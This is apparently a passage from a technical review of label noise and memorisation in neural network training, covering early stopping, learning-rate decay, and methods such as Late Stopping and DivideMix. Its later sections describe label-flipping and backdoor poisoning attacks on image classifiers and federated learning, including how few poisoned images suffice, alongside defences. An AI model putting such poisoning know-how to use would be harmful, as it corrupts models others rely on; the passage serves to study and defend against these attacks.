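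The value of fitting the only training example from a subpopulation depends on how common that subpopulation is. With n training examples, learning a subpopulation with a frequency of about 1/n lowers the error by around 1/n. A far rarer subpopulation will hardly ever appear again, so fitting its only example is useless. One example of each is not enough to distinguish the two kinds, so a model can get the benefit of the useful examples only by fitting the useless ones as well.

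Feldman proved a lower bound on the cost of not doing so:

expected error ≥ lowest possible error + τ₁ × (expected number of single examples the model gets wrong)

τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹]

Here α is the frequency of a randomly chosen subpopulation. The factor α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹ is proportional to the chance that this subpopulation appears exactly once, so τ₁ is the average frequency of the subpopulations that appear exactly once. Feldman's example uses a Zipf distribution, in which the i-th most common subpopulation has a frequency proportional to 1/i. With 50,000 subpopulations and 50,000 training examples, τ₁ is at least about 0.47/n, and about 17% of the examples are the only ones from their subpopulation. Multiplying τ₁ by the number of such examples gives a loss of 8 percentage points. Feldman gives about 7 points for ten equally common classes, presumably because guessing gets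 a tenth of the cases right. The lowest possible error in that setting is about 15%.

Wrong labels weaken the case for fitting isolated examples but don't overturn it. If an example is the only one of its kind, its given label is still the best guess as long as it is more likely to be right than any alternative. The benefit of fitting the example is then multiplied by the margin between the probability of the given label and that of the next most likely one. Under symmetric noise at ρ = 0.4, with ten equally likely classes, that margin is 0.60 − 0.04 = 0.56, so fitting the example still helps, but the benefit falls by almost half. If a mislabelled example has many correctly labelled neighbours, the model can infer the true class from them, so fitting the wrong label is unnecessary and may do harm. An ideal defence would therefore ignore wrong labels in crowded regions and still fit isolated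 examples.

### Evidence from CIFAR-100

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory by measuring how far the prediction for each training example depends on its own label:

self-influence = P(network predicts the label, example included) − P(network predicts the label, example left out)

They call this quantity memorisation even when the label is right, so the term covers more than fitting wrong labels. To estimate it for CIFAR-100, they trained 4,000 networks, each on a random 70% of the training images. More than a third of the images (18,099 of 50,000) had a self-influence above 0.25.

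They then looked for training images in this group that also raised a network's chance of classifying a particular test image correctly by at least 0.15. They found 1,015 such pairs, involving 888 of the 10,000 test images. Of those 888, 774 depended on only one training image. Removing the training images in these pairs, at most 2% of the training set, lowered test accuracy from 76.06% to 73.52%. On the 888 affected test images, accuracy fell from 72.14% to 45.38%, which accounts for nearly all of the overall drop.

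Part of this effect comes from how the dataset was compiled. The pairs with an influence above 0.4 were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same series. But more than 80% of the pairs had a lower influence, and most showed different scenes that look alike. MNIST had only 35 pairs, because its digits vary little. Experiments on MNIST, including Ou and Zhang's comparison of learning rates, are therefore likely to understate how much a defence harms performance on correctly labelled examples in more varied data.

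The images with high self-influence were a mix of atypical, ambiguous and mislabelled examples. The survey *SoK: Memorisation in machine learning* (2023) notes that self-influence alone cannot separate useful rare examples from mislabelled ones. Another survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), warns that fitting errors may lower accuracy when the noise rate is high. Feldman and Zhang's experiments do not show when this harm outweighs the benefit of memorising rare examples, because they used the standard labels of well-curated datasets. Their results support their warning that limiting memorisation or training time will hurt under-represented groups most.

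### Complex patterns need the decay

Starting with a high learning rate and then lowering it might avoid some of the harm to correctly labelled examples. You, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *How Does Learning Rate Decay Help Modern Neural Networks?*, tested this on artificial data with ten classes. Half the examples contained only simple patterns, ten per class, and the other half only complex patterns, a hundred per class. They measured complexity as the entropy of the patterns within a class, log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits for the simple half and log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits for the complex half. They fed the two kinds into a wide residual network through separate input channels and tracked accuracy on each.

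With correct labels, the network learned the simple patterns quickly, and most of the improvement after each decay came from the complex ones. You et al. also trained the network at each of the schedule's three rates, held constant. It learned more of the complex patterns at lower rates, and at the lowest it was about as accurate as with the full schedule. On clean data, the high initial rate therefore seemed to do little except speed up training.

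With 10% noise added, the network trained at the constant low rate fitted more of the noise and was less accurate on the complex patterns than the one trained with the decaying schedule. Memorising noise can therefore reduce accuracy on hard, correctly labelled examples, and limiting it early in training helps the network learn them later. The decay is still necessary, because a constant high rate leaves many complex patterns unlearned.

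The experiment favours learning-rate decay more than many real datasets would. Each complex pattern presumably recurs in several examples, unlike Feldman's isolated ones, so the network can learn it from more than one label. The noise was also light. In Tanaka and colleagues' runs with 45% wrong labels, the network memorised most of the errors after the learning rate fell.

On ImageNet with its ordinary labels, a 50-layer network trained by You et al. reached 54.0% accuracy at the end of the high-rate stage, 69.3% after the first decay and 75.9% after the second. These gains overstate how many patterns the network had missed, because they come partly from random fluctuations in the weights dying down. You et al. argue that the network also learns more complex patterns at each stage, which should be less useful on other datasets. They tested this by applying the network from each stage to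 new tasks with its features fixed, and dividing the gain in accuracy there by the gain on ImageNet. For recognising bird species, the ratio was 0.38 for the second stage and 0.33 for the third. For sketches, it fell from 0.02 to −0.06. This evidence is indirect, since accuracy on a new task may level off for other reasons.

They also tried lowering the rate as soon as the training loss stopped improving. This shortened the ImageNet run from 90 epochs to 81 with no loss of accuracy (75.9% against 75.8%), so the extra time at a high rate was unnecessary. With noisy labels, if the rate decayed earlier, the network would also spend more time at the low rates where memorisation is fastest, unless the whole run became shorter.

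### When the rate vanishes too soon

Decay causes a different problem if it comes before the network has properly started to learn. This explains why mean absolute error reached only about 10% training accuracy on clean CIFAR-100. Its weight for each example, p(1 − p), is tiny when the probability p of the labelled class is close to zero, and with more classes p starts lower. Ou and Zhang treat the initial class scores as random numbers with standard deviation σ, and find that with k classes the average margin Δ at the start is about

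−log(k − 1) − σ²/2 + (e^(σ²) − 1)/(2(k − 1))

They rescaled every loss so that its largest possible weight is 1. With σ = 1, an example with the average margin then starts as follows.

| Classes | Initial margin | Initial p | Weight, mean absolute error | Weight, cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −2.6 | 0.069 | 0.26 | 0.93 |
| 100 | −5.1 | 0.006 | 0.02 | 0.99 |

Suppose that an example's margin Δ rises at a speed proportional to the example's weight. While p is small, the weight under mean absolute error is almost proportional to e^Δ, so the time the margin takes to start rising quickly is proportional to the initial value of e^(−Δ). This takes about 12 times as long with a hundred classes as with ten, but only about twice as long under cross-entropy. Ou and Zhang lowered the learning rate from 0.1 to zero over 200 epochs on a cosine schedule. The margins had barely improved when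 the rate reached zero, so mean absolute error failed on both easy and hard examples.

Rescaling the margin to offset the number of classes raised test accuracy on clean CIFAR-100 to 70.97%, about the same as with cross-entropy. With 40% symmetric noise, the rescaled loss reached 60.57%, compared with 1.29% for the original. A loss can therefore resist noise without underfitting. But the best scaling changed with the noise rate, generally giving less weight to low-margin examples when labels were noisier. Hard clean examples also have low margins, so tuning the loss for heavier noise makes the network learn them more slowly.

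### What early stopping does to small groups

In *When majority rules, minority loses*, Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025) give the clearest recent measurements of how long small groups take to learn. They removed most of the images from one CIFAR-10 class and left the other nine classes unchanged, with correct labels throughout. They then measured how much longer the small class took to reach 90% training accuracy than the training set as a whole. The table gives this extra time as a percentage of the time the whole set took.

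| Images left in the small class | MobileNetV2 | ResNet-18 | ResNet-101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 450% | 292% | 145% |
| 500 | 275% | 164% | 90% |
| 1,500 | 166% | 113% | 64% |
| 4,000 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With 50 images left, the ResNet-18's accuracy on the small class stayed near zero for about 60 epochs. The delay also occurred in datasets that Bachoc and colleagues had not altered. The delay was 45% for bluish satellite images and 416% for high-income women in a census dataset, each group making up about 3% of its dataset. In a two-class version of CIFAR-10, training took 100 epochs to reach 99% overall accuracy and 140 to reach 99% on the minority. They recommend longer training and larger networks, which shortened the delay but did not remove it.

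This advice is harder to follow when labels are wrong. In Baygorrea and Gomes's runs at ρ = 0.4, test accuracy peaked around epoch 5, and the network had memorised half the wrong labels by epoch 20. A small group with the ResNet-18's longest delay would need almost four times as long as the majority, or until about epoch 20. The networks and datasets differ too much to predict this reliably, but the extra epochs that help a small group could easily be the ones in which the network memorises most.

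Other experiments without label noise show the same delay. In *On the Impact of Class Imbalance on the Learning Dynamics* (2026), training accuracy on the minority class fell to 0% in the first epochs and recovered only after the network had learned the majority class. *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (2026) describes a four-class MNIST task in which two classes had ten times as many examples as the other two. Accuracy on the small classes began to improve only after 100 steps. Giving more weight to examples from the small classes made this improvement start sooner, so stopping early reduced accuracy on those classes less.

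Re-weighting small classes is riskier when some labels are wrong. Suppose there are two classes of 1,000 examples and two of 100, and 20% of the labels are wrong under symmetric noise. Each small class keeps 80 of its own examples and gains about 133 from the large classes and 7 from the other small one. Only 36% of the labels for each small class are right, so extra weight would go mostly to mislabelled examples.

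Early stopping can also end training too soon for a dataset as a whole. In *A reproducible and extensible framework for benchmarking competing risks survival models* (2026), two neural networks that predict patients' survival generally did worse with early stopping than when trained for a fixed 300 iterations.

### High rates can help some rare examples

A high learning rate can sometimes help minority examples. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, studied data in which an easy but misleading feature usually agrees with the label. In one dataset, the colour of a digit matched its class in all but 2.5% of the training images. High rates improved accuracy on test images where colour and class were unrelated. In photographs of faces and of birds, they improved accuracy for the group that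 the model classified least accurately.

Barsbey and colleagues attribute this to confident mistakes. At a high learning rate the network's scores grow quickly, so it soon assigns a very high probability to the answer associated with the misleading feature. If the score for that answer leads by 2 in a two-class task, the cross-entropy loss on an exception is 17 times the loss on an ordinary example. With a lead of 6, it is about 2,400 times as large. The exceptions then dominate the updates and push the network towards learning a better feature.

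If the network confidently contradicts a wrong label, that example would have the same huge loss, so this mechanism could also amplify label errors. Two differences may limit the damage. The exceptions in these datasets share a real feature, such as the shape of the digit, and can pull the network in a common direction, while random errors pull it in many. Most of the networks also trained until they fitted every label, so the high learning rate changed which features they used without stopping them from fitting the exceptions. Barsbey and colleagues added no label noise in their experiments, so they did not test whether the benefit survives it.

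### Late Stopping

Even when hard clean examples and mislabelled ones both have high losses, the network's predictions over many epochs might separate them. Yuan, Feng and Liu tried this in *Late Stopping* (2023). For each example, they recorded the first epoch at which the network had predicted the given label for k epochs in a row. Similar images help the network learn the label of a hard clean example, so it tends to settle on that label sooner than on a wrong one.

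The method trains a new network on the whole noisy dataset, well past the point where its test accuracy starts to fall. Training stops once the network has consistently learned a set share of the examples, and the method discards the rest. It then trains a fresh network on the smaller dataset. Each round removes more errors, until the total share removed matches the noise rate, so the user must know or estimate that rate. The method uses the weakened networks from the early rounds only to choose examples.

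Yuan and colleagues compared this ranking with a ranking by loss on 45,000 CIFAR images, of which 18,000 were mislabelled. The table shows how many of the 5,000 most suspicious images were mislabelled, and how many of the 27,000 clean images the full method kept. Picking images at random would give 40% in the first two columns of results.

| Data, 40% noise | Mislabelled, ranked by steady learning | Mislabelled, ranked by loss | Clean images kept | Test accuracy, Late Stopping | Test accuracy, ordinary training |
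|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, symmetric | 99.9% | 91.5% | 26,562 | 88.9% | 79.6% |
| CIFAR-10, input-dependent | 99.3% | 77.3% | 25,915 | 87.4% | 79.9% |
| CIFAR-100, symmetric | 98.9% | 84.7% | 26,120 | 64.1% | 45.7% |
| CIFAR-100, input-dependent | 91.8% | 42.6% | 23,979 | 59.3% | 43.7% |

In the hardest case, ranking images by loss was barely better than chance, so discarding high-loss images would remove clean and mislabelled ones almost indiscriminately. Late Stopping did far better but still lost 11% of the clean images. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that some of the examples it wrongly removes come from rare subclasses. Late Stopping also keeps some plausible errors, such as images that resemble typical members of the class they were wrongly assigned. The network learned these images earlier with their wrong labels than with their true ones, so no ranking by learning time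 could catch them.

Keeping more clean images had only a small effect on average accuracy. On CIFAR-100 with symmetric noise, Late Stopping kept almost 3,900 more clean images than Me-Momentum, another method designed to keep hard examples, but its test accuracy was only 0.6 percentage points higher. The benefit may be concentrated in unusual test images, but Yuan and colleagues did not report accuracy for such groups. Late Stopping took 9.5 hours on this dataset, compared with 7.1 for Me-Momentum. Removing fewer examples per round improved accuracy but required more rounds.

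### Detecting the loss

The damage can be hard to see in overall accuracy. If a group makes up 1% of the test set and its accuracy falls from 80% to 30%, overall accuracy drops by only half a percentage point. A practitioner should therefore track accuracy for each class and each known subgroup every few epochs, and continue at least one run well past the chosen stopping point. If a group is still improving when overall accuracy peaks, early stopping leaves that group's accuracy lower than it would be with more training. Each small group needs enough test examples, because with 50 examples and an accuracy of 80%, the standard error is almost 6 percentage points. The labels on these examples also need to be checked by hand, since most of the labels in a small class can be wrong even at a moderate noise rate.

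Training accuracy gives a rougher warning when the noise rate is known. At ρ = 0.4, a network that fits every clean example and no wrong label has a training accuracy of 60%. If the accuracy is only 50%, the network has missed at least a sixth of the clean examples. An accuracy of 60% doesn't guarantee that the network has fitted every clean example, because memorised wrong labels can make up for the clean ones it missed.

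Many subgroups are not annotated in the data, so finding them requires looking at individual examples. One way is to have people relabel 200 images drawn at random from the training images where the stopped network's prediction differs from the given label. If the defence is working well, nearly all of these images will be mislabelled. If 30% have correct labels, with a standard error of about 3 points, the network is getting many clean examples wrong, and the relabelled images show what kind they are. Repeating the check on a network trained at a high learning rate with weight averaging would help to distinguish errors caused by unlearned patterns from errors caused by weights that have not settled.

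Maini, Garg and Lipton (2022), in *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*, offer a way to decide which images to check first. They train a network on one part of the data, fine-tune it on the other, and record when it forgets each example from the first part. Across several datasets, networks forgot mislabelled examples quickly and rare ones more slowly, while measures taken only during the original training did not separate the two well. Images that the network learned late but was slow to forget are the most likely to be rare and correctly labelled.

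## Annotators' errors and deliberate label changes

Most experiments on label noise flip labels at random, and networks usually learn the true classes before they fit such errors. Human annotators tend to repeat the same mistake on similar images, and an attacker can choose which labels to change. Either kind of error can form a pattern that a network learns as early as the true classes, or earlier.

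### CIFAR images relabelled by people

For *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to relabel the training images of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The new datasets, CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N, pair these labels with the original ones, which are treated as correct.

Three workers labelled each CIFAR-10 image, and about 18% of their labels were wrong. A majority vote lowers ρ to 9%. The hardest version, "worst", uses a wrong label whenever at least one of the three workers gave one. This raises ρ to 40.2% and exaggerates the errors of a typical annotator. In CIFAR-100N only one worker labelled each image, and the noise rate of 40.2% is the workers' actual error rate. Some of these errors are debatable. For a photograph of a man holding a flatfish, the original label is "flatfish", but workers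 tended to choose "man".

The errors are systematic. All three workers agreed on 60.27% of the CIFAR-10 images but were all right on only 59.79%, so they agreed on a wrong label for about 240 images. If they had erred independently and picked wrong classes at random, this would have happened three or four times. In CIFAR-100N, workers confused snakes and worms with each other in about 20% of cases. For a few classes, such as streetcars and shrews, they chose one particular wrong class more often than the right one.

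Annotators' errors also vary within a class, which a transition matrix does not capture. Wei and colleagues divided each CIFAR-10 class into five clusters of similar images and found that the mix of wrong labels differed between clusters. They then made synthetic labels with the same transition matrix but without the differences between clusters, and trained a ResNet-34 on each set of labels. They counted an example as memorised if the network gave any class a probability above 95%. By this measure, the network memorised the human errors more easily than the synthetic ones. Wei and colleagues attribute this to annotators' tendency to mislabel ambiguous or misleading images.

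A network trained with cross-entropy reached 77.7% test accuracy on the "worst" labels and 86.7% on the matching synthetic labels. On CIFAR-100N the difference was only 1.2 percentage points. A matrix for a hundred narrow classes may already describe most human confusions, but the experiment does not test this.

### Ordinary settings and specialised methods

Morales-Brotons and colleagues compared weight averaging with early stopping against published results for specialised methods on the same two datasets. They chose settings, including the stopping epoch, on a held-out fifth of the training images, then retrained on the full training set. The table also includes a network trained on the original labels and a later result by Kang and colleagues, who combined their sharp-decay recipe with semi-supervised learning. All the networks are ResNet-34s.

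| Method | CIFAR-10N "worst" | CIFAR-100N |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 77.7% | 55.5% |
| Early-learning regularisation (ELR) | 83.6% | 58.9% |
| Weight averaging with early stopping | 86.7% | 65.2% |
| ELR+, with two networks and mixup | 91.1% | 66.7% |
| DivideMix | 92.6% | 71.1% |
| Progressive early stopping, semi-supervised | 92.7% | 70.4% |
| Sharp-decay recipe, semi-supervised | 94.8% | 74.3% |
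| Cross-entropy on the original labels | 92.9% | 76.7% |

On CIFAR-100N, label errors lower the accuracy of ordinary training by 21.2 percentage points. Weight averaging with early stopping recovers 9.7 of those points, and DivideMix recovers 15.6. On CIFAR-10N, DivideMix recovers nearly all of the loss and averaging recovers about three-fifths. This is a strong result for averaging, which only keeps a running average of the weights during one ordinary run and stops before the learning rate gets low. A separate test by Morales-Brotons and colleagues found that memorisation sets in when the learning rate gets low.

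DivideMix trains two networks at once and uses each example's loss to estimate whether its label is right. It treats the suspect examples as unlabelled, refines labels with the networks' own predictions, and trains on blends of images. The networks can therefore learn from a mislabelled photograph without learning its wrong label. Early stopping and a high learning rate, by contrast, leave the wrong labels in the training set, so they can only limit how far a network fits them.

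Adding a second network and mixup to ELR, the method of Liu and colleagues, raised its accuracy by 7.5 percentage points on CIFAR-10N and 7.8 on CIFAR-100N. Kang and colleagues give a more direct comparison of the effect of such additions. They first trained a network for 100 epochs with sharp decay, augmentation and weight averaging. They then kept the labels only of images where the network's predictions on two altered copies both matched the given label, and trained for another 200 epochs with the remaining images unlabelled. On CIFAR-100, this raised accuracy from 47.1% to 66.4% with 80% symmetric noise and from 74.8% to 80.5% with 20% noise. The semi-supervised version trained for 100 epochs longer in total, which may account for a little of the gain.

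Ordinary training settings are therefore useful even in a specialised method, because a network that has memorised fewer label errors is better at finding them. They are also less risky than specialised methods when the labels may be clean. On the original CIFAR-100 labels, Co-teaching+, in which two networks select low-loss examples for each other, reached 71.0% accuracy, compared with 76.7% for ordinary cross-entropy and 76.9% for DivideMix. Weight averaging raised the accuracy of an 18-layer network on the original labels from 77.6% to 78.6%.

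### Labels collected from the web

Kang and colleagues also tested their recipe, without the semi-supervised step, on two datasets with naturally occurring errors. Animal-10N contains 50,000 pictures of ten easily confused animals, about 8% of them mislabelled. In Clothing1M, an estimated 38% of labels are wrong. The table compares the gains with those on artificial noise, all for 18-layer networks.

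| Dataset | Cross-entropy | Sharp-decay recipe | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 40% symmetric noise | 82.7% | 92.2% | 9.5 points |
| CIFAR-100, 40% symmetric noise | 52.5% | 70.2% | 17.7 points |
| CIFAR-100, 40% class-dependent noise | 44.5% | 66.8% | 22.3 points |
| Animal-10N | 83.2% | 88.3% | 5.1 points |
| Clothing1M | 70.9% | 73.8% | 2.9 points |

The recipe had the highest accuracy of the nine methods compared on both natural datasets, but the gain on Clothing1M was small for such a high noise rate. Confusion between particular classes cannot fully explain this, since the recipe worked very well on class-dependent noise. Sellers may mislabel whole groups of similar garments, which no schedule can correct. The network may also make fewer passes through a million images and so have less time to memorise errors, even without the recipe. Kang and colleagues tested the parts of their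 recipe separately only on CIFAR-100 with artificial noise, so it is unclear how much of the gain on Clothing1M comes from the learning-rate schedule.

They did not test WebVision. The Label Wave stopping rule came close to the best epoch on that dataset, but those runs did not compare learning-rate schedules.

### When stopping early keeps the error

Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 photographs of wolves in ten groups of 100 similar pictures. The label is +1 for "wolf" and −1 for "dog", and 60 of the photographs are wrongly labelled "dog". If the errors are spread evenly, each group has six of them and an average label of 0.88. If all 60 are in the group photographed in snow, that group's average is −0.2. The noise rate is 6% in both cases. Early in training, a network learns little more than the average of each group, so it will classify all the wolves correctly in the first case, but in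 the second it will classify the wolves in snow as dogs. Stopping early preserves this mistake. Training longer may fit the 40 correct labels in the snow group one by one, but that is unlikely to help the network recognise a new wolf in snow.

This noise is not class-preserving, as Toner and Storkey note in a similar example with wolves. A validation set with the same errors would therefore not reveal the problem. CIFAR-100N's labels for streetcars and shrews are not class-preserving either, and labels from a weaker model may not be if the model consistently misjudges one kind of input.

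Patterned errors do much less damage while the true label remains the most common one. Rolnick and colleagues added 20 noisy labels to MNIST for every clean one and made one wrong class increasingly likely. Accuracy stayed close to its level under uniform noise until that class was almost as common as the right one. They explicitly assumed that the noise came from a random process rather than an adversary, who can concentrate wrong labels wherever a few are enough to form a majority.

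### Label flipping

In a label-flipping attack, an attacker changes training labels but leaves the inputs alone. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) gives the example of spam filters, where relabelling a small share of spam as legitimate mail makes detection significantly worse. The flipped labels can be far fewer than ordinary annotation errors. In a dataset of 50,000 examples, an attacker can mislabel most of a 500-example subgroup by flipping 251 labels, a noise rate of only 0.5%. The same number of random flips would put two or three errors in that subgroup.

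*Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (2025) confirms that the harm depends on which labels are flipped. Its attacker can flip a limited number of labels but cannot alter, add or delete examples. Optimised flips consistently lowered test accuracy more than the same number of random flips. The attack also worked on neural networks, and even when training replaced the mean of the updates with a median or trimmed mean, which limit the influence of outliers.

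The type of model also affects how well it withstands flipped labels. In malware classification, *Robustness of Selected Learning Models under Label-Flipping Attack* (2025) found that a multilayer perceptron and a support vector machine were the most robust and a random forest the least. The perceptron's accuracy before the attack was within 1% of the best model's.

Deliberately flipped labels are hard to detect because an update computed from them can look normal. This is a particular problem in federated learning, where participants, called clients, train a shared model on their own data and send only their updates to a server. *AntiFLipper* (2025) proposes comparing each client's reported accuracy with the accuracy expected from its mix of classes. A client with flipped labels should report an unusually low accuracy, because the shared model disagrees with its labels. When clients' class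 mixes differed moderately, the method found every attacker, with attackers making up 10% to 40% of clients. It was less reliable when attackers falsified their reports and the mixes differed greatly.

### Backdoors

A backdoor attack adds a trigger, such as a small white square, to some training images and usually gives them all a label of the attacker's choice. The trained network classifies ordinary images correctly but assigns any image with the trigger to the chosen class. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (Li, Koren and colleagues, 2021) found that four of six attacks succeeded almost every time when only 250 of the CIFAR-10 training images (0.5%) were poisoned.

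Networks learn backdoor examples before clean ones. Li, Koren and colleagues poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with each of nine attacks and tracked the loss on clean and poisoned images separately. In every case the loss on poisoned images fell much faster, and for six attacks it was almost zero after two epochs. It fell faster still with more effective attacks and higher poisoning rates. The usual explanation of early learning accounts for this, because all the poisoned images share a simple feature and a label, so their gradients add up, while clean images of birds or trucks have much less in common. Early stopping cannot prevent a backdoor of this kind, since the network learns it long before it learns the real classes.

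A defence can instead use the early epochs to find the poisoned images. Simply removing those with a low loss is not enough. Some poisoned images keep a high loss, and a few attacks succeed with only 50 or 100 examples. After about 20 epochs, many clean images have a low loss too. Anti-Backdoor Learning therefore works in two stages. In the first, it replaces each example's loss ℓ with

sign(ℓ − γ) · ℓ

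where the threshold γ is 0.5. Training lowers the loss of an example as usual until it reaches 0.5, when the network gives the label a probability of about 61%, and then pushes it back up. This holds clean images near the threshold, but the poisoned ones drop below it because the network learns them so quickly. The method then isolates the 1% of images with the lowest loss. In the second stage, it trains normally on the rest while raising the loss on the isolated images, which breaks the link between the trigger and the chosen class.

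This removed the backdoor even when half the training images were poisoned. Across ten attacks, the success rate fell to about the level of guessing, with almost no loss of accuracy on clean images. The result also shows a weakness in methods that treat low-loss examples as clean, such as DivideMix and Co-teaching+. These methods find scattered errors but would tend to keep the images that carry a backdoor.

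Later defences try to separate clean and poisoned images more sharply. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) notes that some clean images have as low a loss as poisoned ones. It selects the half of the dataset with the lowest loss, makes the network unlearn the other half, and repeats the split. This produces a strongly backdoored network that can identify poisoned images, and a second network then trains on the remaining images. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) adds a side branch that quickly learns the trigger so that the main network does not. In most cases the attack success rate fell to nearly zero, even with half the data poisoned. Weaker attacks were harder to separate from clean patterns that are also easy to learn.

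Networks usually learn backdoors before clean data, but there are exceptions when training starts from a pretrained network. *Secure Transfer Learning* (2025) examined pretrained image encoders adapted to new datasets. When only the new dataset was poisoned, the network learned clean and poisoned images at a similar pace under one standard attack and learned the clean ones faster under another. Anti-Backdoor Learning then isolated clean images instead of poisoned ones. Early stopping might help against the second attack, but a defender who doesn't know which attack to expect can't assume that the network will learn either type of image first.

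Learning rates affect backdoors in federated learning. Lachnit and Karame (2025), in *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning*, studied the settings of the honest clients, which the attacker does not control. In the published test of one strong attack, A3FL, the honest clients' learning rate dropped sharply just as the attack began. When Lachnit and Karame reran the test with a constant rate of 0.02, the backdoor's average success after the attack fell by about 42%, and the number of rounds for which it still worked on more than half of triggered inputs fell by up to 79%. Accuracy on the main task also fell, by up to 9.7%. With more carefully chosen learning rates, batch sizes and numbers of local epochs, the backdoor's lifespan fell by up to 98.6%, while accuracy fell by 2.9 percentage points.

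A high learning rate probably works here for a different reason than it does with random label noise. The honest clients keep training on clean data, and their larger updates overwrite the backdoor sooner. If the poisoned images stay in a single dataset and return in every epoch, nothing overwrites the backdoor.

### Overfitting in adversarial training

Wrong labels can make a network easier to fool even when they hardly affect its ordinary accuracy. An adversarial example is an input with a small change, often invisible to people, chosen to cause a mistake. *How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020) found that when networks memorised label noise, their error on adversarial examples rose sharply, while ordinary test error grew much more slowly. Early stopping reduced this vulnerability. The large networks of Boncoraglio and Zdeborová may therefore have become easier to fool, even though they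 memorised random labels with little loss of accuracy.

Adversarial training is the standard defence. At each step it finds a change δ, no larger than a chosen radius ε, that raises the loss as much as possible, and then trains on the changed input:

minimise over w: Σ max ℓ(f(xᵢ + δ; w), yᵢ), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Adversarial training overfits badly even on carefully labelled data. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, trained networks on CIFAR-10 and cut the learning rate after epochs 100 and 150. Robust test error, the error on adversarially changed test images, fell to a low of 43.2% shortly after the first cut, then rose to 51.4%. The same happened on other datasets, including SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers.

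| Dataset | Lowest robust test error | Final robust test error |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | 62.7% | 85.5% |

As with ordinary label noise, the first learning-rate cut helps briefly before the network begins to overfit. Smoother schedules gave smoother error curves with the same eventual rise, and their lowest error was higher than with a sudden cut.

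Rice and colleagues found that early stopping worked better than mixup, weight decay and other regularisers used with full-length training. Using 1,000 validation images, they chose a stopping point for an 18-layer network with a robust error of 46.9%, against 46.7% at the best epoch. With early stopping, the original form of adversarial training also matched TRADES, a newer method that had seemed substantially better. However, *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (Dong, Liu and Shang, 2021) points out that accuracy on unchanged images often peaks at a different epoch from robust accuracy, so a single stopping point often can't be best for both.

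They argue that adversarial training creates its own label noise. Changing a picture of a cat may make it look slightly like a dog, but the training label remains "cat" with complete certainty. If the true probability of "cat" has fallen to 90%, they count this as at least 10% label noise. Under their assumptions, and apart from a small sampling error, the noise rate is at least

(ε/2)(1 − q)(σ/L) − (ε²/4)M

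Here q is the average probability of the given label before the change, L limits how fast that probability can vary with the input, and σ and M are its smallest and largest curvatures. For small ε, the bound grows with the size of the change and the ambiguity of the original images. Consistent with this, experiments showed less overfitting for smaller changes and clearer images.

This is a broader use of "label noise" than usual. "Cat" may still be the most likely class for every changed picture, so the labels are too certain rather than wrong. Two controls still support the explanation. In the first, Dong and colleagues changed 5,000 images adversarially once, kept them fixed and trained a network on them in the ordinary way. The network overfitted, so overfitting did not depend on searching for new changes throughout training. In the second, adding random noise to the images, even with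 a much larger radius, caused no overfitting.

Much longer training showed another similarity to label noise. In a large network trained at a constant learning rate, robust test error rose and then fell again after 1,000 epochs, a pattern known as epoch-wise double descent. Overfitting therefore does not require a decaying learning rate, although decay often triggers it.

The strongest support comes from correcting the labels. Dong and colleagues trained one network adversarially, then trained a second on a mixture of the first network's predictions and the original labels. They used validation data to set the mixing proportions and the softness of the predictions automatically. The table gives accuracies for CIFAR-10 under a stronger set of attacks.

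| Training labels | Best robust accuracy | Final robust accuracy | Ordinary accuracy at the best robust epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 47.35% | 41.42% | 82.67% |
| Softened, standard settings | 48.76% | 46.33% | 82.89% |
| Softened, automatic settings | 49.05% | 48.80% | 84.26% |

With the automatic settings, robust accuracy fell by 0.25 percentage points after the best epoch instead of 5.93, which made early stopping almost unnecessary.

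Softer labels could help for another reason, though. Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, attribute the overfitting to the loss of features that several classes share. Wheels, for instance, help to distinguish cars and trucks from animals, but they also raise a car's score for "truck". With all-or-nothing labels, the network can lower its training loss late in training by relying less on wheels. In their main run, the use of shared features increased until about the most robust epoch (108 of 200) and then declined. With softened labels, neither the use of shared features nor robust accuracy declined much. The success of softened labels is therefore consistent with both explanations.

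Other researchers blame too little data or the instability of adversarial training, and *Does Order Matter* (2026) lists several competing explanations without a settled answer. *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) finds the same decline in a related training method and attributes it mainly to the error of estimating from a finite sample. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) still describes this overfitting as a central failure of adversarial training, which early stopping and weight averaging only partly relieve.

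## Language models trained on imperfect labels

Most of the evidence on stopping times and learning rates comes from image networks that start from random weights and train for dozens or hundreds of epochs. With language models, developers usually take a model pretrained on a huge amount of text and fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on labelled examples of the task. Fine-tuning typically lasts a few epochs at a low learning rate, so it already stops early compared with most image experiments. That should leave the model little time to memorise individual wrong labels. But a pretrained model can also learn a pattern from relatively few examples, including a pattern in the labelling errors.

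### Wrong labels in fine-tuning

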